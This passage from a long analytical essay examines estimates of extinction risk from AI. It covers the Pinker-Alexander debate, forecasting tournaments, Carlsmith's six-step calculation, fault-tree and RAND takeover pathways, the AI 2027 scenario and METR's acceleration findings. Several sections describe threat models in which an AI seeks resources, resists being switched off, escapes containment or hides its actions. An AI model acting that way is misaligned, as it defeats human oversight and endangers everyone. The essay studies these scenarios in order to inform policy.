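By 2026 Pinker had changed his mind about part of this. Alexander challenged him that September to a public debate on AI, and Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. His own experience shows that such predictions can be hard to find. In 2017 he bet against Rees's prediction that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020. A pandemic then killed millions, and who deserved to win depends on whether it began in a laboratory.

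Pinker still called most scenarios of doom preposterous, but he conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of the letter. The second concession weakens the comparison with bridges. He takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Like Cremer and Kemp, he wants a different kind of deliberate reasoning.

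Alexander soon replied with an open letter of his own, which began with intelligence. Pinker had argued that every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He therefore objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through people to superintelligence. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, had suggested to Pinker that debates about IQ encouraged people to put animals, humans and machines on one scale.

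Alexander thinks the single scale is roughly correct. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across animal species. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also compares intelligence with size. It may be unclear whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is plainly bigger than both.

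This convincingly answers anyone who thinks that "more intelligent than people" has no meaning, but it is less convincing about what such intelligence could do. The benchmark evidence comes from existing models, which companies have trained in broadly similar ways, and does not show how a much more capable model would gain power over the world.

Alexander then turned to Pinker's record. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that in 2022 Pinker had been more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, an early language model, while Aaronson and Alexander had been more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was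 alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would "improve exponentially". Later models answered such questions easily.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified. Later that month, Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* treated it as established and reported that Anthropic had cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

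Pinker (2026) answered at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which attacked *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker remarked that 2027, which the forecasters had considered the most likely year, was only about six weeks away. But they meant the most likely year for the arrival of AI far more capable than people. If 2027 passes without such AI, that would count against the scenario's timing but wouldn't test its claim about extinction.

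He also noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want it regulated, but neither wants a ban. They still differ on policy, because Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

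### What AI progress can settle

Alexander was right that language models would outgrow their early mistakes, as later models showed. Their performance also supports his view that many abilities improve together as developers build larger models, although it cannot show where the improvement will end.

AI's success in mathematics is a much weaker test of Pinker's claim about experiments. A mathematician can prove a theorem without waiting for cells to grow or a factory to open, so this success is little evidence of how fast an AI could learn to build weapons or run an economy. The speed of AI's progress in laboratory work would be better evidence.

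It is even harder to test whether intelligence brings a drive for power. Researchers can observe whether today's agents gather resources or resist being switched off, but this behavior does not show what a superintelligence would do. A weak system that behaves well may lack the opportunity to behave badly, and one that behaves badly may be imitating stories in its training data. Better benchmark scores do not help, because they measure capability, and Pinker and his critics agree that a system could be highly capable.

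### The record of the rationalist forecasts

If the danger from AI is real, rationalists identified it early. Their forecasts of what AI would be able to do have also been better than Pinker's since 2019, though Yudkowsky's earlier ones were poor. Outside AI, writers on LessWrong were urging readers to prepare for Covid-19 in late February 2020, while many officials still described the risk to the public as low. Alexander also gave percentages for his yearly predictions, and when he scored them, roughly the right share had come true. These successes involved familiar kinds of event and quick feedback, so they give limited support to forecasts about superintelligence.

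Nobody can yet say whether rationalists have estimated the size of the danger correctly. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two theories, one that there is no danger and the other that there is a 20% chance of extinction, spread evenly over 20 years. After five years without a catastrophe, they should still give the second theory a 49% chance of being true. If most of the danger comes late, those five years are even weaker evidence against it.

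The forecasts changed what people did, sometimes with the opposite of the intended effect. They helped create a field of safety research and some of the leading AI companies. Pinker finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release AI come from the group that warned about it. By November 2026, the warnings had spread much further. Common Dreams reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and urged the industry to put safety first. It also reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development.

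There is less evidence about whether people stick to a decision based on these forecasts once it requires sacrifice. A blogger or a politician gives up little by calling for a pause. The founders who accepted the warnings and went on to build AI have the most to lose, but many of them concluded only that AI was dangerous and never decided to hold back.

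## Putting a probability on extinction by AI: forecasters and models

Pinker described probabilities of extinction as moods with decimal points, and estimates for AI do vary widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero.

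Philip Tetlock's earlier tournaments had shown that people can learn to forecast the near future, and he wanted to know whether organised debate could do better. In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for volunteers, he proposed to test how useful human judgment is on questions that some thoughtful sceptics considered indeterminate. Other researchers have tried to calculate the probability of extinction by AI from the probabilities of the steps leading to it, as Rasmussen's team did for reactor accidents.

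### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate, mostly on near-term political and economic questions. The other 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 12 each on nuclear and biological dangers, 9 on climate change and 15 on long-term risks in general.

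According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers later merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Participants submitted new individual forecasts throughout, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions.

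The organisers could reward accuracy on questions with answers due in a few years, but not on extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the prize. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and score better the closer they get. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to listen to the other side, but it rewards them for predicting opinions correctly even when those opinions are false.

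In the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The medians for all causes come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The medians for AI come from Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute. The experts in the AI rows are only the AI experts.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
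|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about extinction by AI. The experts' median probability was about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but even a 0.38% chance of killing 8 billion people means about 30 million expected deaths.

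Whether these forecasts favour concentrating on AI depends on whether one counts only deaths by 2100 or future generations too. The superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%) but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of humanity, these figures would imply similar numbers of expected deaths by 2100, about 44 million from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. Someone who also cares about future generations will look mainly at the risk of extinction, which is five times as high for AI.

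The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on prevention, the superforecasters ended up giving the most to nuclear war. They probably favoured AI for the extra resources because they thought it was more neglected. Their answers give some support for making AI a research priority, even though they put the danger below 1%.

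The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people give priority to risks from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. We would expect this pattern if the arguments for worrying are good, but also if people who already worry are more likely to read them.

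The wording of a question can also greatly affect the answer. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower if people were asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the effect on them is presumably smaller, but it could still be large. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger conceded that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

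### Four months of argument

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of debate did not materially change either side's views. They found this hard to reconcile with participants weighing evidence methodically. They suggest that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, because they did not risk embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else would be.

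The first half of that pattern is easier to excuse than the second, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024.

The format is probably partly to blame. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length from an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and he thought that 59 questions spread the effort at persuasion too thinly. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, he had little evidence to offer in reply. Other participants recalled losing energy before the experts and superforecasters had met.

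Disagreement about whether AGI would arrive explains only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high. Sceptical participants stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. Worried participants replied with the familiar arguments that an AI might seek resources and resist being switched off, and added that it might need to succeed only once.

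Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the probability of extinction by AI at 33%. He found the tournament awkward because he could not accuse the participants of having bad incentives or not understanding probability, and he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. The change may explain some of the inconsistency that Pinker later criticized. But Alexander also said that he could not get his intuition any lower, which somewhat supports the remark about moods.

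### What would change their minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were worried about AI, and the other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking, and the median worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

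The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement does not seem to have come from misunderstanding.

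The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-term danger. In one of the institute's examples, a worried forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%. If it does not, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives back the figure she started with:

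$$0.20 \times 6.2\% + 0.80 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

Anyone who expects to be more worried in 2030 should already be more worried now. A question is informative when its possible answers would lead to very different estimates, but it helps resolve a disagreement between two people only if they can expect the answer to bring their estimates closer together.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this about 1% likely by 2030, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe roughly tenfold, to 1%. Without such a finding, the worried group would lower its estimate somewhat. Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5,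 or by about 5%. The much-debated economic effects of AI over the next few years made a poor crux.

The two groups' longer-term forecasts were surprisingly close. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humanity as the main force shaping the future. The worried group expected this by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

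Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast change will happen, which affects how long people will have to fix what goes wrong. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. Both starting points are defensible, and months of discussion about AI gave no one a reason to switch.

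The groups can agree on some policies without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

### Scoring the first forecasts

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores on 38 of them. The experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at the level of a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and the results of three tests of language models, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

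If the four results were independent, multiplying their probabilities together would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they should count for little more than a single result, which would favour the experts by about 2.5 to one.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups had expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individually, they did no better than a rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no better than the trend rule. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock and colleagues had argued that better foresight over one to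 five years would be enough to justify such tournaments, a standard these results do not yet meet.

Participants' accuracy on short-range forecasts had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks, including extinction. So nobody can yet settle the dispute by pointing to one side's record.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, are weak evidence for the sceptics' view. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by AI, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole. But the superforecasters' high scores came from predicting one another, as Hadshar noted, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

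The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its members have continued to underestimate AI progress. In one survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After seeing newer models' results, the institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This does not show that the heads of AI companies were right, because their warnings of imminent superintelligence went far beyond most of the panel's forecasts.

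By June 2026, superforecasters expected advanced AI sooner than experts did, whereas in 2022 they had expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI in 2028 to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this in 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts. The superforecasters' change of mind about capabilities does not necessarily mean they changed their view of extinction risk, because much of the two groups' disagreement about that risk had remained even on the assumption that AGI arrives.

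Questions whose answers depend on opinion are also easy to misreport. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. It first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion attached to *Introducing LEAP*.

### Multiplying six guesses

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate the risk instead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he broke the risk through 2070 into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The claims concern AI systems that can make plans, understand their own situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power.

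| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems and afford to do so | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, such as $1 trillion worth | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
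| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The product is very sensitive to small disagreements. Suppose that someone accepts the structure but lowers every probability by a quarter, so that the first becomes 49% instead of 65%. The result is then

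$$0.051 \times 0.75^6 \approx 0.009$$

or about 0.9%, less than a fifth of Carlsmith's figure. Someone more pessimistic, who cuts each claim's chance of being *false* by a quarter, gets about 13%. No single change here would make for much of an argument, and together they cover most of the range between complacency and alarm.

Another objection is that splitting a claim into many steps lowers the estimated probability, whatever the true probability is, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a person thinks an event has a 50% chance and then divides it into six steps. To be consistent, she must give the steps an average probability of about 89%. If she cautiously gives each step 80%, her estimate for the event falls to 26%. If she divides the same event into twelve steps at 80% each, it falls to 7%.

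People make this mistake partly because they avoid probabilities near 100%. They also tend to judge each step as things stand today, when they should judge the later steps assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance of surviving each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove the estimate wrong, since 2% chances sometimes come up. But a candidate who has survived three stages is plainly stronger than Trump was that summer, so his chances in the fourth should be better.

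Carlsmith correctly made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, but such probabilities are hard to estimate. Intuitions from our world may not apply to one in which companies have deployed power-seeking systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The product of such estimates may therefore be too low, but we can't infer from this objection how much too low it is, or that the true figure is high.

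Calculations like this are unlikely to bring the two sides together. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps, no matter how someone multiplied the probabilities, while the worried group was more willing to rely on such arguments.

### Models without a headline number

Barrett and Baum (2016) kept the steps and left out the numbers. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* they drew a fault tree like those for reactors, with the catastrophe at the top and its causes below. Two things must both happen: an AI becomes able to dominate humanity, and it then acts unsafely. The first requires that

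- AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself;
- people build an AI that can begin the process;
- containment fails.

The second requires that

- the developers fail to give the AI safe goals;
- the AI does not come to adopt safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it.

All six conditions must hold, so preventing any one of them prevents this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum thought the probabilities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They used the tree to show which conditions a precaution would affect. For example, boards that review risky projects might stop anyone from building the AI. Keeping the AI disconnected from the world, or having other AIs police it, would strengthen containment.

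The six barriers could fail together. A company hurrying to beat a rival may neglect both containment and safe goals, and an AI clever enough to escape containment may be hard to deter. The tree also covers only one route, in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence and seizes control.

Any single probability of "catastrophe" depends on a judgment about whether humans losing control counts as one. Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the idea, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that a permanent loss of human power would be one.

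In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked how an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They found it hard to think of a nuclear war scenario that would kill everyone, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Disease looked more plausible, but even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to kill them too. Manufacturing and releasing enough of the most powerful greenhouse gases might make the planet uninhabitable.

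In each case the AI would need to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, win people's help or hide its actions from them, and keep itself running after people were gone. The three researchers could not rule extinction out, and they gave no overall probability. Their analysis is still useful because it identifies capabilities that people can watch for. It is less informative about an AI that kills people as a side effect, or about methods of killing people that no human has thought of. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also decline to give a probability in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an unreviewed preprint, and warn that evidence of serious harm from AI is not yet evidence of a complete path to extinction.

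### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who later argued for treating AI as a normal technology, think that governments should not rely on such numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three possible grounds for a forecast: induction, deduction and subjective judgment. Insurers use induction when they assess a driver from the records of many similar drivers, and astronomers use deduction when they calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory. Extinction by AI has no record of similar events and no such theory, so forecasters are left with subjective judgment. We have reason to trust their judgment only where we can check it against results, which nobody can do for events this rare.

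Worried forecasters might answer that the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species are similar events. But one could equally compare AI with earlier new technologies, none of which has ended humanity. The choice of reference class largely determines the estimate, and the evidence does not settle that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about the reliability of the numbers. The tournament further supports their view, since skilled and motivated people studied the same question for months and their final estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

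Karger replies that policymakers rely on forecasts anyway, usually without stating them. A legislature that does nothing about AI is acting as if the danger were negligible or beyond its power to reduce. He would rather state these assumptions openly so that others can challenge them, and he compares the institute's work to the regular surveys of economists' inflation expectations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, already supports its case with the 20% that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio once gave for a catastrophic outcome and the 10% to 25% that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave for something going catastrophically wrong. Those figures are two individuals' opinions, whereas a median from a tournament would at least have faced some criticism.

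How much this matters depends on what a government is deciding. If a programme of safety tests would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction by AI, it would save about 300,000 lives in expectation if that risk is 0.38%, and 16 million if it is 20%. At a cost of a few billion dollars, the programme would be worthwhile at either figure. A worldwide halt to AI development would also delay any benefits AI might bring to medicine or prosperity, so it could easily be worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.38%. The estimates therefore matter most for the decisions with the greatest downsides, where relying on them is also hardest to defend.

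*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers only "rough numerical guesses" about the probability of extinction. It asks instead how high a probability society should tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. Somebody must still judge whether the real risk is above that limit, but this is easier than estimating the risk itself.

### Clearer disagreement

In the tournament and its sequel, the two sides reached almost no agreement on the probability of extinction by AI. They do now have a fairly exact account of where they differ, including which events by 2030 would change their estimates and how little most of those events would change them. The results also showed that the two sides do not disagree simply because sceptics expect AI to stall or because worried people fail to understand the sceptics.

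If AI does threaten extinction, people identified the danger in advance, and the forecasters then tried to estimate how likely it was. Nobody can say whether their estimates are correct. Even human survival to 2100 would be weak evidence, favouring the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a ratio of only 1.03 to one.

There is little evidence that the estimates have changed what governments or companies do. No government or AI company is known to have tied a decision to these forecasts, so it is not yet possible to see whether such a decision would hold once it required sacrifices. Even for ordinary geopolitical questions, American intelligence agencies made little use of forecasting systems that had proved accurate. Karger attributed this partly to bureaucracy and partly to officials wanting an explanation they could examine, not just a number.

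## Two proposals for AI policy: prepare for superintelligence, or treat AI as normal technology

Governments have to set AI policy without an agreed probability of disaster, so their choices depend heavily on how they expect the technology to develop. In April 2025 two groups published widely read, conflicting accounts of that development. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker later attacked, describes superintelligence arriving within three years, and the group that wrote it now wants AI companies to pause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to prepare for shocks instead of trying to stop the technology.

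### How AI could speed up AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others. The story follows a fictional American company that trains AI mainly to help with its own research. By early 2026 the company improves its methods 50% faster than it could without AI. By September 2027 it makes a year's worth of progress every week, and it has superintelligence by the end of that year.

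Lifland explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026) that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true but gives readers something specific to examine. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

The scenario depends on a version of the feedback that Yudkowsky described, with AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. The feedback is weak while AI can do only part of the work. In an invented example, a research team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

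$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

Even instant coding would only double the pace of research. To speed it up further, AI must also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments, for instance by choosing them so well that the team needs fewer. Forecasters call this skill research taste, and *AI 2027* assumes that AI will acquire it.

Faster AI development leaves less time to correct mistakes. If safety researchers need six months to notice a dangerous flaw, find its cause and fix it, a company working at ten times the ordinary pace makes what would normally be five years of progress in that time, and the flawed system does much of the work on its successors. In *AI 2027*, the company finds evidence that its best system is misaligned when a Chinese rival is about two months behind, and a committee has to decide whether to stop. In one ending, the company continues and nearly everyone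 dies. In the other, it falls back on a weaker system that people can understand, and later builds a superintelligence that answers to a small group of officials and executives.

### Stopping before AGI

People who accept this mechanism want to act before research accelerates, because they expect to have little time afterwards. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies are not on track to align an AI able to replace their researchers, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

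In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that banned any training run above $10^{24}$ operations. Outside researchers think that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as many. Members would register even fairly small clusters of AI chips and allow inspections. Controlling chips is sensible because only a few companies can make the best ones. But better training methods keep lowering the number of operations that a given ability requires, so the treaty would also restrict some research, which inspectors would find much harder to check than chips.

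In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre asks governments to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He would allow systems with one of these properties and, with much more care, systems with two. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly capable but can do only one thing. Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI, an idea close to the one Karnofsky put to Yudkowsky in 2012. He thinks these tools, used by human scientists, could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

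If a tool acts on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee of its limits, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Programmers can already prove simple facts about short programs, and he hopes AI will help them prove, for example, that people can always switch off a complex system. Such a proof would be much better than a developer's assurance, but it would cover only the properties someone had thought to specify. It could also rest on a mistaken description of the world, as the safety arguments for colliders could.

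He also argues that it is safer to err by waiting. If AGI has benefits that tools cannot provide, humanity can collect them later, whereas a fatal mistake is permanent. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and people who died in the meantime would never benefit. If AGI would save a million lives a year that tools could not, a ten-year delay would lead to 10 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. That is about a third of the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk, and less than a hundredth of a 20% estimate.

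The calculation doesn't consider whether companies and countries would respect the line. Customers have already paid companies to turn tools into agents, and they would presumably pay for the last of the three properties too. Aguirre argues that no country would win a race to build AGI, because an uncontrollable AGI would take power from the state that built it. This gives a government good reason to want a treaty only if it also believes that AGI would be uncontrollable.

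### How the scenario has fared

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software | 85% | 74.5% |
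| Yearly revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | by June | by October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, and counting every prediction equally would give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors used the lower figure because they did not want computing power to dominate the result, which was a fair choice and did not favor them.

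The scenario ends in December 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 51 months ($33/0.65$) and end in the middle of 2029. The authors added another year, which moved the end to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can do was 2028 when the scenario appeared and 2030 by November 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported faster progress than they had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again in August.

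The largest change came in November 2026, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Applying that share to the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives

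$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

or a pace about 1.7 times the historical one because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up this large a chance of less than 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or the measurement was. Take 4% as the chance before the METR study, and assume that such a study would report the speed-up nine times in ten if it were real. If the study would also report it one time in ten when it was not real, the chance that it is real is

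$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.9}{0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.96 \times 0.1} \approx 27\%$$

If false alarms happen only one time in fifty, the answer is 65%. Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence, but how much they should have changed their view depends heavily on how reliable the study is.

Outsiders can hardly judge that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but such self-reports are unreliable. Programmers whom METR timed in early 2025 took longer with AI tools than without.

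OpenAI published fuller data the same month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, on a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses internal OpenAI data to compare the scenario with real work. He reports that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas most research is messier. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so it is unclear whether it is ahead of OpenAI or its benchmark scores exaggerate what has changed.

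### Three speeds of change

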